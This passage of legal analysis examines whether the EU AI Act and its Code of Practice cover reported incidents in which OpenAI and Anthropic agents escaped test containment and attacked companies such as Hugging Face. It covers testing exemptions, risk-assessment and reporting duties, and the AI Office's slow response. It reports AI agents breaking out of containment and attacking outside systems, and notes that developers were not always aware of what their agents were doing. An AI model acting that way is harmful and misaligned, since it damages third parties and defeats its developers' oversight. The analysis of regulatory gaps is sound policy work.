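The Next Web identifies one of the two OpenAI models as Sol, the company's flagship at the time. Customers can normally already use a flagship model. If Sol was available in the EU when the agents attacked Hugging Face, Article 2(8) gives OpenAI little protection, because it covers only testing "prior to" release. Scannell's claim that the Act does not apply to testing is too broad for a model already on sale.

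Under the Commission's guidelines, removing a filter for a test would not create a new model, because the versions with and without the filter come from the same pre-training run. This would weaken OpenAI's case if it argued that the version it tested differed from the one it sold, for example because the test version had fewer safeguards.

The same guideline could also help a developer, because a new version may share the grace period that older models have until August 2027. The Commission would therefore need to know when each model's training run first led to a product in the EU. Either side could challenge how the guidelines group versions, because they do not bind the courts.

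Even if Article 55 applies, its duties do not fit the incidents equally well:

| Duty under Article 55 | Model already on the EU market | Model never released in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Applies, and gives the Commission its best case | Disputed |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure | Applies, but mainly concerns theft and attacks on the model | Probably does not apply |
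| Report serious incidents | Applies if the incident was serious enough | Probably does not apply |

The security duty mainly requires companies to stop outsiders from attacking or stealing a model. It would clearly also apply if a model copied its own parameters to another computer. Article 55 does not expressly deal with an agent that attacks another company while its parameters stay on the developer's servers. Poor containment fits better under the risk assessment duty, because the developer should have considered what the agent might do if it reached the internet.

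An escape alone would not prove that the developer had assessed the risks badly, because even a careful company can miss an unknown flaw in its software. The Commission would need to compare what the company expected before the test with the precautions it took, and check whether it had ignored warnings. The company's internal risk assessments would be more useful for this than a description of the attack.

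### Models that have never been released

Whether the law reaches an unreleased model depends largely on how that model relates to the developer's existing products. Suppose a company sells Model A in the EU and is testing two unreleased models. Model B is a new version built on A's pre-training run, while Model C comes from a new run. All three escape and attack a French company.

| Model | Does Article 55 apply to the test? |
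|---|---|
| A, already on sale | Probably, unless a grace period applies |
| B, an unreleased version of A | Probably, if the courts accept the Commission's guidelines |
| C, from a new training run | Probably not, at least until release |

Model C is the hardest case for the Commission because two provisions of the Act exclude it. Article 2(8) exempts the testing, and the definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out pure research models that are not yet on the market. The Commission can cite the word "development" in Article 55, but it would need a court to give that word more weight than the two explicit exclusions.

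The Commission's case would be stronger if the company were already using Model C in its business, because the Commission treats some internal use as placing a model on the market. Using a model to write much of the code for a company's chatbot might count, but safety testing alone probably would not, even if a test went wrong.

The Code of Practice gives the Commission another way to question signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They commit in its safety chapter to assess and mitigate risks throughout a model's life, including during development, so the Office can ask whether they have done so. But the Commission could fine them only for breaching the Act itself.

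This leaves a gap in the law, because a developer's most capable model is often one it has not released, and that model could do serious damage before launch. Treating an escape as a market launch would stretch the Act's definitions to close the gap. Lawmakers could instead amend Article 2(8), for example to require secure containment when developers test models above a certain capability.

### A problem with the dates

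Even a strong case about released models has a timing problem. The Commission could not fine providers until 2 August 2026. The OpenAI attack took place in July, and Anthropic disclosed its three incidents before August. EU law generally does not allow an authority to impose a penalty that did not exist at the time of the conduct.

The Commission could avoid much of this problem by focusing on what happened after 2 August. If a company kept using an inadequate risk assessment into the autumn, the breach would have continued after the power to fine began. The November questions about changes to safety practices could help establish this. The Office also asked about all containment breaches, so the answers may reveal later incidents. The timing problem affects fines more than other measures, because an order to reduce a current risk does not punish past conduct.

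The question about Article 2(8) may stay open for years. The EU courts could settle it only if a company challenged a binding decision. If the Commission instead accepts commitments from OpenAI or Anthropic to improve containment, the courts may never rule on it.

### What companies reported and what reached Brussels through the press

Virkkunen told ECO that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office, but that the reports did not give the Office an overall picture. She said it had sometimes learned of incidents from the press, but did not specify which ones. She also said that companies, including developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic, were not always aware of what their own agents were doing.

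A company has not necessarily broken the law if the Office first learns of an incident from a newspaper. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents, but many escapes may cause too little harm to qualify. Others may involve unreleased models or affect only people outside the EU. The uncertainty about whether the law covers models still being tested therefore extends to reporting. Cautious companies will report anyway, but others may decide they don't have to.

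The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to send a first report about a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, starting when they learn that the model was involved. If an agent attacks a website in March and the developer finds out in June, the five days start in June. The deadline is therefore of little use if developers do not monitor their agents closely enough to notice an attack.

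The Office's November question about all containment breaches goes further than the ordinary reporting duty because it also covers escapes that caused no harm. Those cases could show whether a developer had warnings before a serious attack, and whether the incidents in the press were rare accidents or part of a pattern. But the companies can only report the escapes they have detected, so even honest answers may undercount them.

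### How the three bodies responded

The AI Office sent its first requests just 22 days after its new powers began, but it did not send OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents until 6 November, 14 weeks after officials confirmed that both companies had briefed them. The law allowed the Office to send those questions in August without consulting anyone, so it did not cause the delay.

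Some of the delay may have been reasonable. The companies were cooperating, and the Office first had to read the documents they had volunteered. It also had few staff, and may have wanted a firmer legal position before asking about tests. But agents can cause new damage within days. In November, after spending the autumn discussing the problem in public, the Office still did not know how many incidents there had been or which had affected Europe.

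The scientific panel improved the questions but had little influence on when the Office first acted. Virkkunen described the Office's requests on security, evaluation and monitoring in August, six weeks before the special meeting, although Punto Informatico suggests that the Office sent them on the experts' advice. The European Commission credits the panel only with questions it contributed after 9 October, which the Office sent four weeks later.

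The panel could have tried to speed things up by issuing a qualified alert. But its members had been in office for only about two months when the incidents became public, and a majority of them would have had to agree. An alert would also have added little to what the Office already knew about the Hugging Face attack. The panel could be more useful when neither the developer nor the press has reported an incident, if one of its members learns of it.

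The AI Board had no formal part in either round of requests. Governments heard about the incidents in the autumn, but neither of their known discussions produced a published opinion on what the Office should do. The Board will matter more if the Office wants to test one of the models involved, because it must consult the Board first.
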